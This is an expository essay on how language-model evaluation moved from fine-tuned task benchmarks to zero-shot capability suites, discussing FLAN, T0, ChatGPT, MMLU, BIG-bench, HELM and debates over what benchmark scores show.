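In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) started from a Google model with 137 billion weights. They grouped 62 existing datasets into 12 clusters by type of task and wrote ten templates for each dataset. To test entailment, they trained a version of the model on the other clusters, except for paraphrase datasets, which they considered too similar to entailment. They did the same for the other types of task they tested and called the resulting models FLAN. Each round of training took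 about 60 hours on 128 processor cores and added less than 2% to the number of pretraining steps.

With the template that did best on development data, FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets and few-shot GPT-3 on 10. Instruction tuning often improved the model greatly. It raised zero-shot accuracy from 41.8% to 77.4% on OpenBookQA and from 76.9% to 94.1% on IMDB film reviews. The IMDB result was close to the 95.5% of a fine-tuned BERT-large, although this version of FLAN had seen no sentiment data during instruction tuning.

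Fine-tuned systems still scored higher in most of the comparisons. In the paper's results for language understanding, FLAN's average over its templates was higher than the listed fine-tuned score in 8 of 37 rows. Two of those rows compared FLAN with T5-11B on different versions of TriviaQA's test data, and the other six compared it with BERT-large. One of the six was for ANLI's third round, where FLAN scored 47.0%, BERT-large 43.5% and few-shot GPT-3 40.2%.

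By 2021, BERT-large was no longer a strong baseline. On HellaSwag, FLAN scored 56.4%, above BERT-large's 47.3% but far below the 85.6% that Brown and colleagues had listed as the best fine-tuned result a year earlier. FLAN also beat BERT-large on two pronoun tests, Winogrande and the original Winograd set, but it did not beat the best systems in that earlier list. On StoryCloze, where the model picks the right ending for a short story, and on PIQA, FLAN beat even those systems, but by 1.5 points or less.

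When Wei and colleagues trained the model on the same tasks without instructions, or with only the name of the dataset, it did substantially worse on new tasks. Instruction tuning helped little when a test item was already an unfinished text to complete. It improved scores on only three of seven tests of common sense and pronoun reference, many of which took this form.

The other group, Sanh, Webson and colleagues, trained a much smaller model in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021). Their 11-billion-parameter model, T0, was based on T5 and trained on prompts that 36 volunteers had helped write. They excluded four types of task from its training: entailment, pronoun resolution, sentence completion and deciding which sense of a word a text uses. T0 matched or beat every GPT-3 model's zero-shot score on 9 of 11 datasets. The comparison was fairly strict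 on T0, because its score was the median over all the prompts for a dataset, while GPT-3's came from one prompt.

The groups got different results with small models. Wei and colleagues found that instruction tuning made models with 8 billion weights or fewer worse at new tasks, and suggested that the training tasks had used up the models' capacity. Sanh and colleagues saw improvements even at 3 billion weights. They thought T5's different pretraining and their own more varied prompts might explain why the results differed, but left the question to later work. Their result shows that small size alone does not cause the harm Wei and colleagues saw.

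For GPT-3, "zero-shot" meant that the prompt contained no solved examples and that the model had not been fine-tuned on any task. FLAN and T0 were fine-tuned on many labelled examples, so for them the term meant that none of those examples came from the task being tested. A high score from such a model shows that training on some tasks carries over to others, but not that labelled data is unnecessary, since the developers still collected it for related tasks.

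This definition also depends on where one task ends and another begins. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that assigning datasets to clusters was partly subjective. Sanh and colleagues mostly grouped datasets by format, because a category such as common sense ranged from school science to American cultural norms.

Zero-shot evaluation in the older sense had not always excluded solved examples either. Sanh and colleagues noted that many websites consist of trivia questions with answers, which amount to labelled training data for tests like TriviaQA. Wei and colleagues learned from GPT-3's developers that its "zero-shot" prompts for DROP and SQuAD 2.0 had included solved questions about the same passage.

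### PaLM prompted and PaLM fine-tuned

Comparing a prompted model with a fine-tuned copy of itself holds model size constant. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Is ChatGPT a General-Purpose Natural Language Processing Task Solver?*, list such figures for Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM. On RTE it scored 72.9% zero-shot and 95.8% after fine-tuning. On CB it scored 51.8% zero-shot and 100% after fine-tuning. This version of CB has only 56 items, but a difference of 27 items is far too large to be chance.

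Part of that gap probably came from PaLM failing to identify the task from the prompt. FLAN has about a quarter as many weights, yet it scored 84.1% on RTE and 83.9% on CB without examples from either dataset. T0, which is much smaller still, scored 80.8% and 70.1%. If training on other tasks can raise smaller models to these scores, PaLM may have had much of the ability needed for entailment before fine-tuning. Fine-tuned PaLM still beat both models by more than 10 points on each test.

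PaLM did better on BoolQ, where its zero-shot accuracy of 88.0% was only about 3 points below the 91.2% of a fine-tuned T5-11B. PaLM reached that score without fine-tuning on BoolQ's training set, but it had nearly 50 times as many weights as T5.

### ChatGPT against seven specialists

ChatGPT had instruction tuning and further training on human preferences between answers. Qin and colleagues tested it zero-shot on 20 datasets in June 2023 and concluded that it often did worse than models fine-tuned for a given task.

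Their summary compares ChatGPT with "fine-tuning" on all 20 datasets, but for the 13 reasoning datasets, such as arithmetic word problems, the "fine-tuning" scores come from few-shot prompts to models like PaLM and OpenAI's Codex. ChatGPT won 4 of these 13 comparisons. On GSM8K, for instance, it scored 78.9% when told to think step by step, while Codex scored 63.1% with worked examples. These results compare one way of prompting with another, so they don't show whether a fine-tuned model would have done better.

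ChatGPT had a truly fine-tuned rival on the other seven datasets, and it lost to the best one every time:

| Dataset | Task | ChatGPT, zero-shot | Best fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Sentiment of film reviews | 93.7 | 97.5 |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions about a passage | 87.3 | 91.2 |
| RTE | Entailment | 85.9 | 95.8 |
| CB | Entailment | 89.3 | 100.0 |
| MuTual | Choosing the next reply in a dialogue | 76.2 | 93.5 |
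| SAMSum | Summarizing chats (average ROUGE) | 31.0 | 40.5 |
| CoNLL-2003 | Finding and classifying names (F1) | 53.2 | 94.6 |

The gaps on sentiment and BoolQ were under 4 points and were partly due to answers in the wrong format. Although the instructions listed the allowed answers, ChatGPT sometimes labeled a review "neutral" or "mixed", or responded to a BoolQ question by saying the answer was unclear. A fine-tuned classifier cannot make this mistake because it can only choose among the labels in its training set.

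CoNLL-2003 requires a system to mark every name in a text as a person, place, organisation or "miscellaneous". ChatGPT did fairly well on people, with 87.2 F1 against 97.4 for a fine-tuned system called Flair, but scored only 4.1 against 83.0 on miscellaneous names. What counts as miscellaneous depends on the annotators' decisions, which a fine-tuned system can learn from its training set, as BERT could on SQuAD. For example, ChatGPT marked "Bowling", which the annotators had not marked. Some of the reference labels also look wrong. "AMERICAN FOOTBALL CONFERENCE" is plainly an organisation but is not labelled as one.

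Much of the 41-point gap on CoNLL-2003 may therefore reflect missing information about the labels, which a better prompt could in principle supply. Qin and colleagues tried asking for each type of name separately with GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model that had scored about the same as ChatGPT, and the overall score fell from 53.5 to 34.8. They did not report testing a prompt that explained the annotators' rules in detail.

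Summaries raise a similar problem. ChatGPT's summaries averaged 36.6 words and the reference summaries 20.0, and extra words lower a ROUGE score. But when the researchers asked for at most 25 words, the average length fell to 22.8 and the score dropped from 31.0 to 30.6, so length alone does not explain the gap. ROUGE scores are also higher when a summary uses the same words as the reference, and a fine-tuned system learns to do this by training on thousands of summaries in the same style. Readers might like ChatGPT's summaries just as much as the fine-tuned system's.

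The MuTual result is harder to explain in this way, because each item has one correct reply and the score is simple accuracy. ChatGPT beat fine-tuned versions of BERT (65.7%) and RoBERTa (69.5%), a later model of the same kind, but was about 17 points behind BiDeN, a system designed for dialogue. BiDeN's advantage came from its design as well as its training data. A tester who compared ChatGPT only with BERT would have concluded that prompting had already overtaken fine-tuning.

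These scores describe ChatGPT as it was in June 2023. Language models have improved greatly since then, so the table is a poor guide to whether a current model would trail the same specialists, and by how much. The reasons for the gaps should persist even if the gaps shrink, because a training set is still useful when the correct answer depends on conventions the prompt doesn't state.

### What fine-tuning costs

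The main expense in building a fine-tuned system is labelled data. The best Romanian-to-English system in GPT-3's comparison was trained on 608,000 labelled examples and scored 39.9 BLEU, while GPT-3 scored 39.5 with 64 examples in its prompt. A company that already has the translations may gain the extra 0.4 points cheaply, but prompting is the better choice for one that would have to commission them. Brown and colleagues also pointed out that large training sets are difficult to collect for some useful tasks, such as criticising a short story, and that the collection must be repeated for each new task.

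Fine-tuned models can need less computation than prompted ones. Devlin and colleagues could fine-tune BERT in about an hour, and the finished system was small. GPT-3 was often too large to run on the benchmarks' test servers, which is why many of its scores come from development data. Wei and colleagues listed the cost of running FLAN among its limitations. Prompting takes less work to set up, but a small fine-tuned model uses less computation for each answer. An organisation that needs to label millions of similar documents may therefore prefer fine-tuning even if both methods are equally accurate.

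Wei and colleagues also tried prompt tuning, which leaves the model's weights fixed and uses labelled examples to train only a short series of vectors placed before the input. They trained ten vectors for each SuperGLUE task, using either the full training set or 32 examples. In both cases FLAN did better than the same model without instruction tuning, often by more than 10% with 32 examples. FLAN had seen no tasks of the same type during instruction tuning, so training on other types of task had made it easier to specialise.

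## Why attention moved from the task to the model

Surveys of language-model research describe a change in what evaluators try to measure. *Evaluating Large Language Models* (Guo, Jin and colleagues, 2023) traces it from the early 1990s, when the MUC evaluations scored systems on extracting particular facts from text. SQuAD, GLUE and SuperGLUE followed in the 2010s. Guo and colleagues write that when large models given only a prompt began to rival fine-tuned models, evaluators moved from "task-centered benchmarks" to "capability-centered assessments", and many new benchmarks came without training data. A capability is a general ability, such as mathematical reasoning, that evaluators infer from performance on many items because they cannot observe it directly.

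*Toward Generalizable Evaluation in the LLM Era* (Cao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes this shift as one of two main transitions in the field, alongside the move from manual to automated evaluation. The paper attributes the shift to the fact that language models perform every task by generating text, which blurs the boundaries between tasks and means each prompt can count as a task of its own. It therefore sorts benchmarks by five capabilities: knowledge, reasoning, instruction following, understanding of images and other media, and safety.

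Many of the tests they sort are old. TriviaQA and Natural Questions appear under knowledge, while COPA and WSC, two of the eight SuperGLUE tasks, appear under commonsense reasoning. A correct answer on COPA used to count towards a score for identifying causes and effects. In the new scheme, the same answer counts as evidence of common sense, a much broader ability.

The change is also incomplete. According to *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026), most benchmarks still measure performance on particular datasets or tasks without specifying which capability they test or what a failure implies about the model's other abilities. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), a review of 88 sources, describes a literature dominated by general-purpose evaluation. These descriptions can both be true because evaluators now test models on a wide range of material and draw general conclusions, but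 mostly use items written for particular tasks.

### Tests without training sets

Prompting made new tests much easier to build. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a test of 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected its 15,908 questions from free online sources, such as practice questions for the US Medical Licensing Examination. The researchers reserved five questions per subject as examples for the prompt and about 1,500 for choosing settings, which left almost 89% for testing, whereas SQuAD had used most of its data for training. Under the older approach, each of MMLU's 57 subjects would also have needed a training set, including those with only about 100 test questions.

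Running the tests is also simpler without fine-tuning. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) tested 30 models on 42 scenarios, where a scenario is a task in a particular domain and language. This took 4,939 runs, $38,001 in fees for commercial models and about 19,500 hours of processor time for open ones. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) instead fine-tuned every model for every test. They tried three training settings for each combination of 61 models and 24 benchmarks, so they needed 4,392 training runs before computing the final scores. They left out models with more than 14 billion weights because these would have required too much computation.

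By 2022, most record-breaking language models came with only zero-shot or few-shot results, as Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022) noted in *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* They gave three reasons: zero-shot use needs no labelled examples, it avoids the complexity of fine-tuning and deploying a model, and it tests whether a model generalises to unseen tasks. The first two are matters of convenience, and explain why evaluators could run so many tests but not why they began to treat the results as facts about the model. Evaluators had already broadened their tests before prompting became the usual method. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025) credits GLUE with establishing multi-task evaluation, and GLUE supplied training sets for its tasks.

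### The same model on every test

A GLUE average often combined scores from several fine-tuned copies of a model, but in a prompted evaluation a single set of weights produces every answer. If one model beats another on the same items with the same prompts, the difference must come from the models or from how well the prompts suit them.

Liang and colleagues built HELM around this idea. They wrote that their object of evaluation was the language model, "not a scenario-specific system", and that they therefore had to control how they adapted each model to a scenario. They gave every model the same prompts with five examples. Earlier results were too incomplete to compare models this way. On average, developers and other researchers had tested a model on only 17.9% of HELM's 16 core scenarios, and HELM raised this to 96%. The original papers on Google's T5 and on an early Anthropic model had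 no evaluation dataset in common. Even when two models had scores on the same test, such as HellaSwag, one model might have been fine-tuned and the other only prompted.

Evaluators could also have controlled for adaptation by fine-tuning every model on the same data with the same method, as Zhang and colleagues later did. But fine-tuning requires access to a model's weights or a provider that offers the service, and many of the models people most wanted to compare were commercial. HELM's 30 models came from 12 organisations, and outsiders could reach some of them only through a company's interface, but evaluators could prompt all of them. The need for a common procedure is therefore a better explanation than low cost alone, because it accounts for both the choice of prompting and the new focus on the model.

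However, prompting does not compare all models on equal terms. Liang and colleagues acknowledged that some models may be better suited to particular prompts or adaptation methods, and that a model that did poorly in their tests might do well under other conditions.

### GPT-3's case against fine-tuning

In the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues gave three reasons for wanting to avoid fine-tuning. One was the cost of labelled data, and the other two concerned what a benchmark score means.

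Brown and colleagues argued that large models are prone to learning accidental patterns when developers fine-tune them on narrow data. Suppose the people who wrote an entailment dataset often produced false statements by adding "not". A fine-tuned model could then label any sentence containing "not" as a contradiction, without comparing the two sentences in each pair, and still score well on the test set because the same people wrote it. The larger the model and the narrower the data, the more such patterns the model can find. Brown and colleagues concluded that a fine-tuned model's benchmark score, even at nominally human level, "may exaggerate actual performance on the underlying task".

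Brown and colleagues' last reason was that people do not learn most language tasks from large labelled datasets. A person can usually sort happy sentences from sad ones after a one-line instruction or a couple of examples. They therefore thought that one-shot or even zero-shot tests might be the fairest way to compare models with people. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly restricted MMLU to zero-shot and few-shot evaluation, which they considered closer to how people take tests.

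The argument about accidental patterns fits other researchers' earlier findings, including the drop in SQuAD-trained models' scores on text from new sources. But GPT-3's own results do not test it, because Brown and colleagues did not fine-tune GPT-3 and so could not compare the fine-tuned and original versions on unfamiliar data. Prompting removes the patterns peculiar to one benchmark's training set, but they acknowledged that a zero-shot model can still rely on accidental patterns that are common throughout its pretraining text.

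MMLU's first results also count against a general distrust of fine-tuned models. Hendrycks and colleagues tested UnifiedQA, a version of T5 fine-tuned on several question-answering datasets, without training it further on MMLU. With 11 billion weights it scored 48.9%, while GPT-3, with 175 billion weights and examples in its prompt, scored 43.9%. Even a UnifiedQA model with 60 million weights scored 29.3%, while GPT-3 models with up to 13 billion weights scored about 25%, the score expected from guessing. UnifiedQA must have learned something from its fine-tuning that was useful beyond the datasets it trained on. Part of this could be how to answer questions in the expected form, but that cannot be all of it, since picking the right option usually also takes knowledge of the subject.

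Brown and colleagues pointed out that the comparison with people has a weakness, because GPT-3 sees far more text in pretraining than a person sees in a lifetime. A person and a model given the same one-line instruction have therefore had very different preparation. Using the same prompt makes the test conditions alike, which is useful for comparing scores, but it does not show that the two learn equally efficiently.

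### Saturated suites and the search for headroom

When Hendrycks and colleagues introduced MMLU in 2020, they noted that models had nearly saturated GLUE and SuperGLUE and were approaching saturation on tests of common sense such as HellaSwag. Since models were still clearly worse than people at understanding language overall, the researchers suspected that the benchmarks were missing important parts of language understanding.

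Saturation gives evaluators a reason to write harder tests, but those tests can still be task-specific and have training sets, as SuperGLUE showed. The response in 2020 was different partly because prompting restored room for improvement on tests that fine-tuned systems had nearly saturated. On SuperGLUE, GPT-3 scored 18 points below humans, while the best fine-tuned system had almost matched them. Hendrycks and colleagues noted that allowing only zero-shot and few-shot evaluation made MMLU more challenging.

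Researchers also wanted to test what models had learned in pretraining, which fine-tuned benchmarks had mostly ignored. The pretraining data included all of Wikipedia, thousands of books and a great many websites, including a lot of specialised material, but few existing tests covered what was in it. A test of this knowledge works best if the model gets no further training beforehand, which is one reason researchers moved to broad tests that used prompts.

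The extra headroom in capability tests did not last. Cao and colleagues report that accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 74% to 95% within two years. They see a basic mismatch between test sets, which must stay a manageable size, and models, whose abilities keep growing. Saturation therefore helps explain when evaluators looked for new tests, but it only weakly explains why those tests measured capabilities, since capability tests saturate too.

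### Scaling research and general-purpose products

Researchers who build larger models want to know what the extra size achieves overall. Perplexity is one measure, but it doesn't show what a model can do. Brown and colleagues trained eight versions of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and plotted their average accuracy on 42 benchmarks. The zero-shot average rose steadily with size, and the few-shot average rose faster.

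The chart gave readers a quick impression of many results, but Brown and colleagues warned that it "should not be seen as a rigorous or meaningful benchmark in itself". They were right to be cautious, because they had chosen which 42 benchmarks to run, and the average accuracy across them has no obvious meaning. The chart does show that larger models generally did better on those benchmarks, which was what they needed for an argument about scale.

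*Benchmarks as Microscopes* (Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) mentions a later, extreme case, a 2023 chart from Anthropic with its vertical axis labelled simply "intelligence". The paper argues that neither perplexity nor benchmark averages can fully support popular claims about how general intelligence grows with scale, and that with a different test set or metric, performance can even fall as models get larger.

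Commercial products created a wider demand for overall measures. ChatGPT gained more than 100 million users within two months of its launch, according to Guo and colleagues, and those users could ask it for anything. Developers of such products cannot list every task in advance. Zhang and colleagues add that releasing a separate model for each use would be impractical, so developers aim for one that is good at most things and need a way to tell whether they have succeeded.

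Products cannot have started the shift, because GPT-3's 42-benchmark average and MMLU both appeared in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. They probably did more to sustain it, by giving buyers and the public a reason to care about models' overall capability, which had mainly concerned researchers. None of the surveys measures how much each cause contributed. What researchers wrote at the time suggests that prompting let them give unchanged models a common test, and that scaling research gave them an early reason to do so.

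### From untrained success to general ability

Attention also moved to the model because of a belief about what benchmark scores are evidence of. Saxon and colleagues describe a common assumption that a language model's good score is stronger evidence of general capability than the same score from a fine-tuned model, because nobody deliberately trains language models on the benchmark's training set.

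1. Nobody trained the model for this task.
2. The model does well on a test of the task.
3. A model that does well without training for a task is probably drawing on an ability that is useful for many tasks.
4. So its score is stronger evidence of general ability than a fine-tuned model's score would be.

The third step often goes unstated. It is plausible because a fine-tuned model can do well by learning patterns specific to one dataset, and an untrained model has had no chance to learn them. A likelihood ratio expresses the same idea in terms of probability:

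ratio = P(good score | general ability) / P(good score | no general ability).

A ratio of 1 means the score is no evidence either way, and a higher ratio means stronger evidence for the ability. The numbers in this table are invented to illustrate what the argument depends on.

| How developers prepared the model | P(good score), with ability | P(good score), without | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on the benchmark's training set | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.6 |
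| Prompted, with no preparation for the task | 0.70 | 0.10 | 7.0 |
| Prompted, after training on similar tasks | 0.90 | 0.45 | 2.0 |

The argument works well in the first two rows. The unprepared model is less likely to get a good score, but a good score from it is much more informative. In the last row, most of that advantage is gone, although the tester has used the same kind of prompt and would report the result as zero-shot. The argument's strength therefore depends heavily on whether the first premise is true.

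That premise was already uncertain for GPT-3. Brown and colleagues described a range of possibilities for what a model does with a few-shot prompt. Its pretraining text may have contained demonstrations just like the test items, the same task in another format, or a general task such as question answering in another style. At the far end of the range, the model learns an entirely new skill from the prompt. They thought that unscrambling words and using invented ones came closest to new learning, while GPT-3 must have learned to translate in pretraining. "Not trained for this task" is a good description of the last case but a very bad one of the first, and readers cannot tell from a benchmark score which case applies.

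Developers have since made the premise less likely to hold. FLAN and T0 were trained on dozens of labelled datasets before their zero-shot tests, and *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) describes a growing set of techniques for adding task-relevant data to pretraining itself.

Such training can change which model looks more general. Wang, Roberts and colleagues pretrained six kinds of model, each with more than 5 billion weights, and tested them zero-shot on up to 30 datasets. After pretraining alone, the best design was like GPT-3's, which processes text from left to right and learns to predict the next token. After further training on many prompted tasks, the best models were those that could process the whole input at once and had learned by filling in hidden words. An evaluator who compared zero-shot scores without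 knowing which models had received the further training could easily misjudge which design generalises better.

The second premise, that the model does well, has become much better supported since 2020. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, above the 34.5% scored by crowdworkers without special training but less than half of the 89.8% that Hendrycks and colleagues estimated for experts. Its accuracy ranged from 69% on US foreign policy to 26% on college chemistry, which was close to chance. Current models do far better, but an average can still hide large differences between subjects, and a claim about general ability requires good results across most of them.

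The unstated third step can fail even when the first two premises are true. Saxon and colleagues give the example of the cleaner wrasse, a reef fish that eats other fishes' parasites. In one experiment, animals had to work out the best order in which to eat from food sources that differed in reliability. The wrasse solved the problem faster than chimpanzees, orangutans and a researcher's four-year-old daughter. Wrasse make a similar choice every day when they decide which fish to clean first, so evolution had prepared them for the puzzle even though nobody had trained them on it. Their success is good evidence of that particular skill, but not that they are generally cleverer than apes.

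Pretraining could prepare a language model for many separate tests in the same way. A model that learns a thousand narrow skills from the web may do well on a broad benchmark and still fail on a task that needs a skill it has not encountered. GPT-3 showed a small version of this problem. Hendrycks and colleagues found that it could spell out the acronym for the order of arithmetic operations but completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3.

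### Checking the inference with equal fine-tuning

Researchers can test this conclusion. If prompted scores reflect general ability better than fine-tuned ones, models that lead on one prompted test should also tend to lead on others, at least as consistently as they do after fine-tuning.

Zhang and colleagues compared the two. They ranked their 61 models on each of the 24 benchmarks, first zero-shot and then after fine-tuning each model on that benchmark's training data. They measured agreement between two rankings with Kendall's τ, which looks at every pair of models and asks whether both rankings put the pair in the same order:

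τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs.

Identical rankings have a τ of 1, and unrelated ones have a τ of about 0. Without ties, two rankings put a share (1 + τ)/2 of the pairs of models in the same order. The average τ between benchmarks was 0.52 zero-shot and 0.76 after fine-tuning, which corresponds to agreement on about 76% and 88% of model pairs. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Between the two mathematics tests, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84, so the zero-shot rankings had differed a good deal even within a single subject.

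This is the opposite of what the argument implies. Zhang and colleagues argue that zero-shot rankings disagree because some models had already trained more than others on similar tasks, a difference that fine-tuning evens out. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar result for GSM8K and MathQA, using a method that adapts each model to a test without a training set.

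The finding does not restore trust in the old leaderboards, because their entrants chose their own data and methods, whereas Zhang and colleagues gave every model the same preparation. It also applies only to how models rank, and a fine-tuned model's accuracy may still overstate how well it would do on unfamiliar text. Most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice tests, and the largest model had 14 billion weights, so it is uncertain whether rankings of today's leading models would change as much.

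When a benchmark came with a training set, everyone knew how competitors could prepare. Without one, developers can still prepare, but they decide privately what to train on. *Leaderboard Incentives* uses game theory to argue that current benchmarks encourage such preparation, and that tuning every model before testing would rank models by their underlying quality.

### General scores and particular uses

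Saxon and colleagues object to general benchmarks as well as to inferring general capability from success on tasks a model was not trained for. They argue that benchmarks can either aim for generality or "be valid and useful". To show that a test measures an abstract capability such as reasoning, its makers would have to show that passing requires that capability. This may be impossible, since copying from an answer key would also earn full marks. In their view, adding more tests does not solve the problem, because any collection covers only a tiny part of the tasks people might set.

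Saxon and colleagues' main example is an Air Canada chatbot that promised a customer a bereavement discount that did not exist. A Canadian court held the airline liable. Saxon and colleagues assume that the chatbot ran on a GPT model, and they note that GPT-3.5 was close to the best available on a huge range of general benchmarks. Those scores did not predict this failure. The airline could have found it by testing the chatbot against each rule in its own policy.

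They propose that developers test for such failures automatically. Experts in a field would write the rules a chatbot must follow. A second language model would then play difficult customers, such as a child pulling a prank or a panicked traveller, and a program would check the chatbot's answers against the rules. Because the conversations change with every run, a developer cannot train a model to memorise them.

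The example is a persuasive argument that an airline should test a chatbot on airline policy before putting it in front of customers, whatever its general scores. But the airline first has to choose which of dozens of models to try, and writing and running a detailed test for all of them would be expensive. *Beyond Leaderboards* assumes that teams use general leaderboards to shortlist models and then test those models on their own application.

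Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give the best general defence of capability scores along these lines. Developers offer language models for general use, while each user cares about particular tasks. A useful score must therefore be abstract enough to be informative about many tasks and easy enough to obtain. Freiesleben and Zezulka accept that current tests often lack a sound method. They argue that to support a claim about a capability, evaluators need a theory of what it is and how it relates to other capabilities, and test items that represent the behaviour the theory predicts. They also find it ironic that researchers originally adopted benchmarks to get away from grand claims about general intelligence and now use them to make such claims.

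Saxon and colleagues concede part of this defence. They call comparing models a legitimate need and accept that people will want to describe the general capabilities of systems they use for everything. They disagree with Freiesleben and Zezulka mostly about whether better methods could make general scores informative enough to be worth having.

Benchmark scores don't need to be very informative to help a buyer draw up a shortlist. In the zero-shot results of Zhang and colleagues, knowing which of two models did better on one benchmark would have let a buyer predict the winner on another about three times in four. That is much better than chance but too unreliable to settle a close choice. Buyers who plan to use a model as it comes also have less reason to worry about the first premise, because they benefit from any training the developer has done on tasks like theirs, and a zero-shot score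 rightly includes it. Zhang and colleagues accept that finding out how ready a model is for use still requires testing it directly. Buyers who intend to fine-tune a model themselves would learn more from scores obtained after equal fine-tuning.

Regulators have a harder problem, because they may have to judge a model before anyone knows what people will use it for. Unlike an airline, they cannot replace a general assessment with a test of one application. A ranking is not enough either, because it doesn't show whether a particular model can do the thing they are worried about. An overall score can help them decide which models to examine first, but they then need tests of specific abilities.

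## What the general capability suites contain and how they changed

A general capability suite is a collection of many tests, usually without training sets, meant to describe a model as a whole. Its overall score is useful to a buyer or a regulator only if the tests cover what they care about. Suites differ in how their tests were chosen. MMLU is a collection of exam questions, BIG-bench contains tasks that other researchers were invited to submit, and HELM's tests were chosen to fit a plan of what to measure.

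### MMLU and its exam questions

Hendrycks and colleagues chose subjects that people have to study, because many earlier benchmarks tested common sense that almost every child has. Some subjects come at several levels. High school psychology questions resemble those of Advanced Placement exams, which American pupils take for university credit, while professional psychology draws on practice questions for a licensing exam. The test also depended on which questions the students compiling it could find for free, so a different group of students might well have ended up with a different list of 57 subjects. Subjects that fitted no other category or had fewer free questions, such as marketing and accounting, went into a category called "Other".

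The test set has 14,079 questions, at least 100 per subject. All are multiple choice because Hendrycks and colleagues wanted a test that was simple to score and knew of no standard metric for free-form text.

One question in high school mathematics is "How many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100?" The options are 75, 76, 22 and 23, and the correct answer is 76. To test a language model on this question, the tester starts the prompt with "The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about high school mathematics." The tester then adds the question, the four options lettered A to D, and the word "Answer:". A zero-shot prompt contains nothing else. For a five-shot test, the tester inserts five other questions from the same subject before this one, each with the correct letter after "Answer:". Every question in a subject gets the same five examples, whereas Brown and colleagues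 had drawn new ones for each question when they tested GPT-3.

The tester counts the most probable letter as the model's answer. If a model gives B a probability of 0.4 and the other letters 0.2 each, it earns the same mark as a model that gives B 0.99. Accuracy doesn't measure how confident a model is. Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-3's average confidence could differ from its accuracy by up to 24 percentage points.

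Without examples, GPT-3 scored about 37.7%, about 6 points below its few-shot score. Its few-shot accuracy was 50.4% in the social sciences but only 36.7% in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). Nine of its ten worst subjects were in STEM, and most of these involved calculation. At the time, the model had to give a letter immediately after "Answer:", so these scores probably understate how much mathematics it could have done if allowed to write out its steps.

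### BIG-bench and HELM

BIG-bench, released in 2022, has more than 200 tasks, which about 450 authors contributed through an open call. They wrote tasks they believed were beyond the language models of the day, on topics from linguistics and physics to social bias. Most tasks are lists of inputs and answers that a tester can run with no examples or a few, and the rest are short programs that interact with the model. The first models tested did poorly compared with people. The open call brought in ideas that a small team would not have had, but it also meant that the suite's coverage depended on what its contributors found interesting.

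Liang and colleagues saw a common weakness in BIG-bench, SuperGLUE and EleutherAI's set of tests. They described these as collections of datasets, each with one standard way of posing the task and one main metric, usually accuracy. Nobody can tell from such a collection what is missing. For HELM, they therefore first classified the possible uses of a language model and the qualities people might want from it, and then chose which to test.

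The result is a grid. Its rows are 16 core scenarios, which cover six kinds of task that users care about, such as answering questions, finding information and summarizing. Its columns are seven metrics:

- accuracy
- calibration (whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy)
- robustness (whether it copes with changes such as typing errors)
- fairness (for example, whether it copes with a change of dialect)
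- bias
- toxicity
- efficiency

Liang and colleagues filled 98 of the 112 cells in HELM's grid of scenarios and metrics. Another 26 scenarios test particular skills and risks, including reasoning, copying copyrighted text and writing disinformation. HELM covered only English at first, and its paper has a section on what the suite lacks.

The extra metrics exposed some weaknesses. A model with 530 billion weights from Microsoft and Nvidia had the third-best accuracy on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, at 72.6%, but its accuracy fell to 38.9% when Liang and colleagues altered the inputs to test robustness. Meta's OPT, with 175 billion weights, was the best model at predicting tweets but was much worse at predicting those in African American English than those in White English. Across all scenarios, though, accuracy, robustness and fairness were strongly correlated, so choosing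 models by accuracy alone would usually have picked out much the same ones.

HELM gave every model the same simply worded five-example prompts, both to make the comparison fair and because Liang and colleagues wanted to encourage developers to build models that respond to plain language without "model-specific incantations". The top model on accuracy, robustness and fairness was text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. An Anthropic model with 52 billion weights also ranked in the top three on each measure. Apart from some much smaller OpenAI models, these were the only instruction-tuned models in the study. Liang and colleagues took this as evidence that instruction tuning has broad advantages. Plain prompts may also have suited these models better than the others, and a test with one prompting method cannot separate the two explanations.

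### The software that runs the tests

HELM specifies both the tests and the method, but many evaluators want to choose their own tests and still get comparable results. They often use EleutherAI's Language Model Evaluation Harness. The user names a model and some benchmarks, and the program builds the prompts, runs the model and computes the scores. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, a paper by the harness's developers (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), describes it as deliberately neutral about which benchmarks matter. It comes with a default way of running each benchmark, which users can change.

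Such defaults are necessary because most older benchmarks came out before prompting was common. Biderman and colleagues put a selection of well-known tests on a timeline and found that evaluators still ran only two, MMLU and the mathematics test MATH, as the original papers described. The others had no official code for prompted models, so each laboratory wrote its own and made many small decisions, such as how to handle the one question in the ARC science test that has five options instead of four. On MMLU, averaging the 57 subject scores instead of counting every question equally changes the result by several percentage points.

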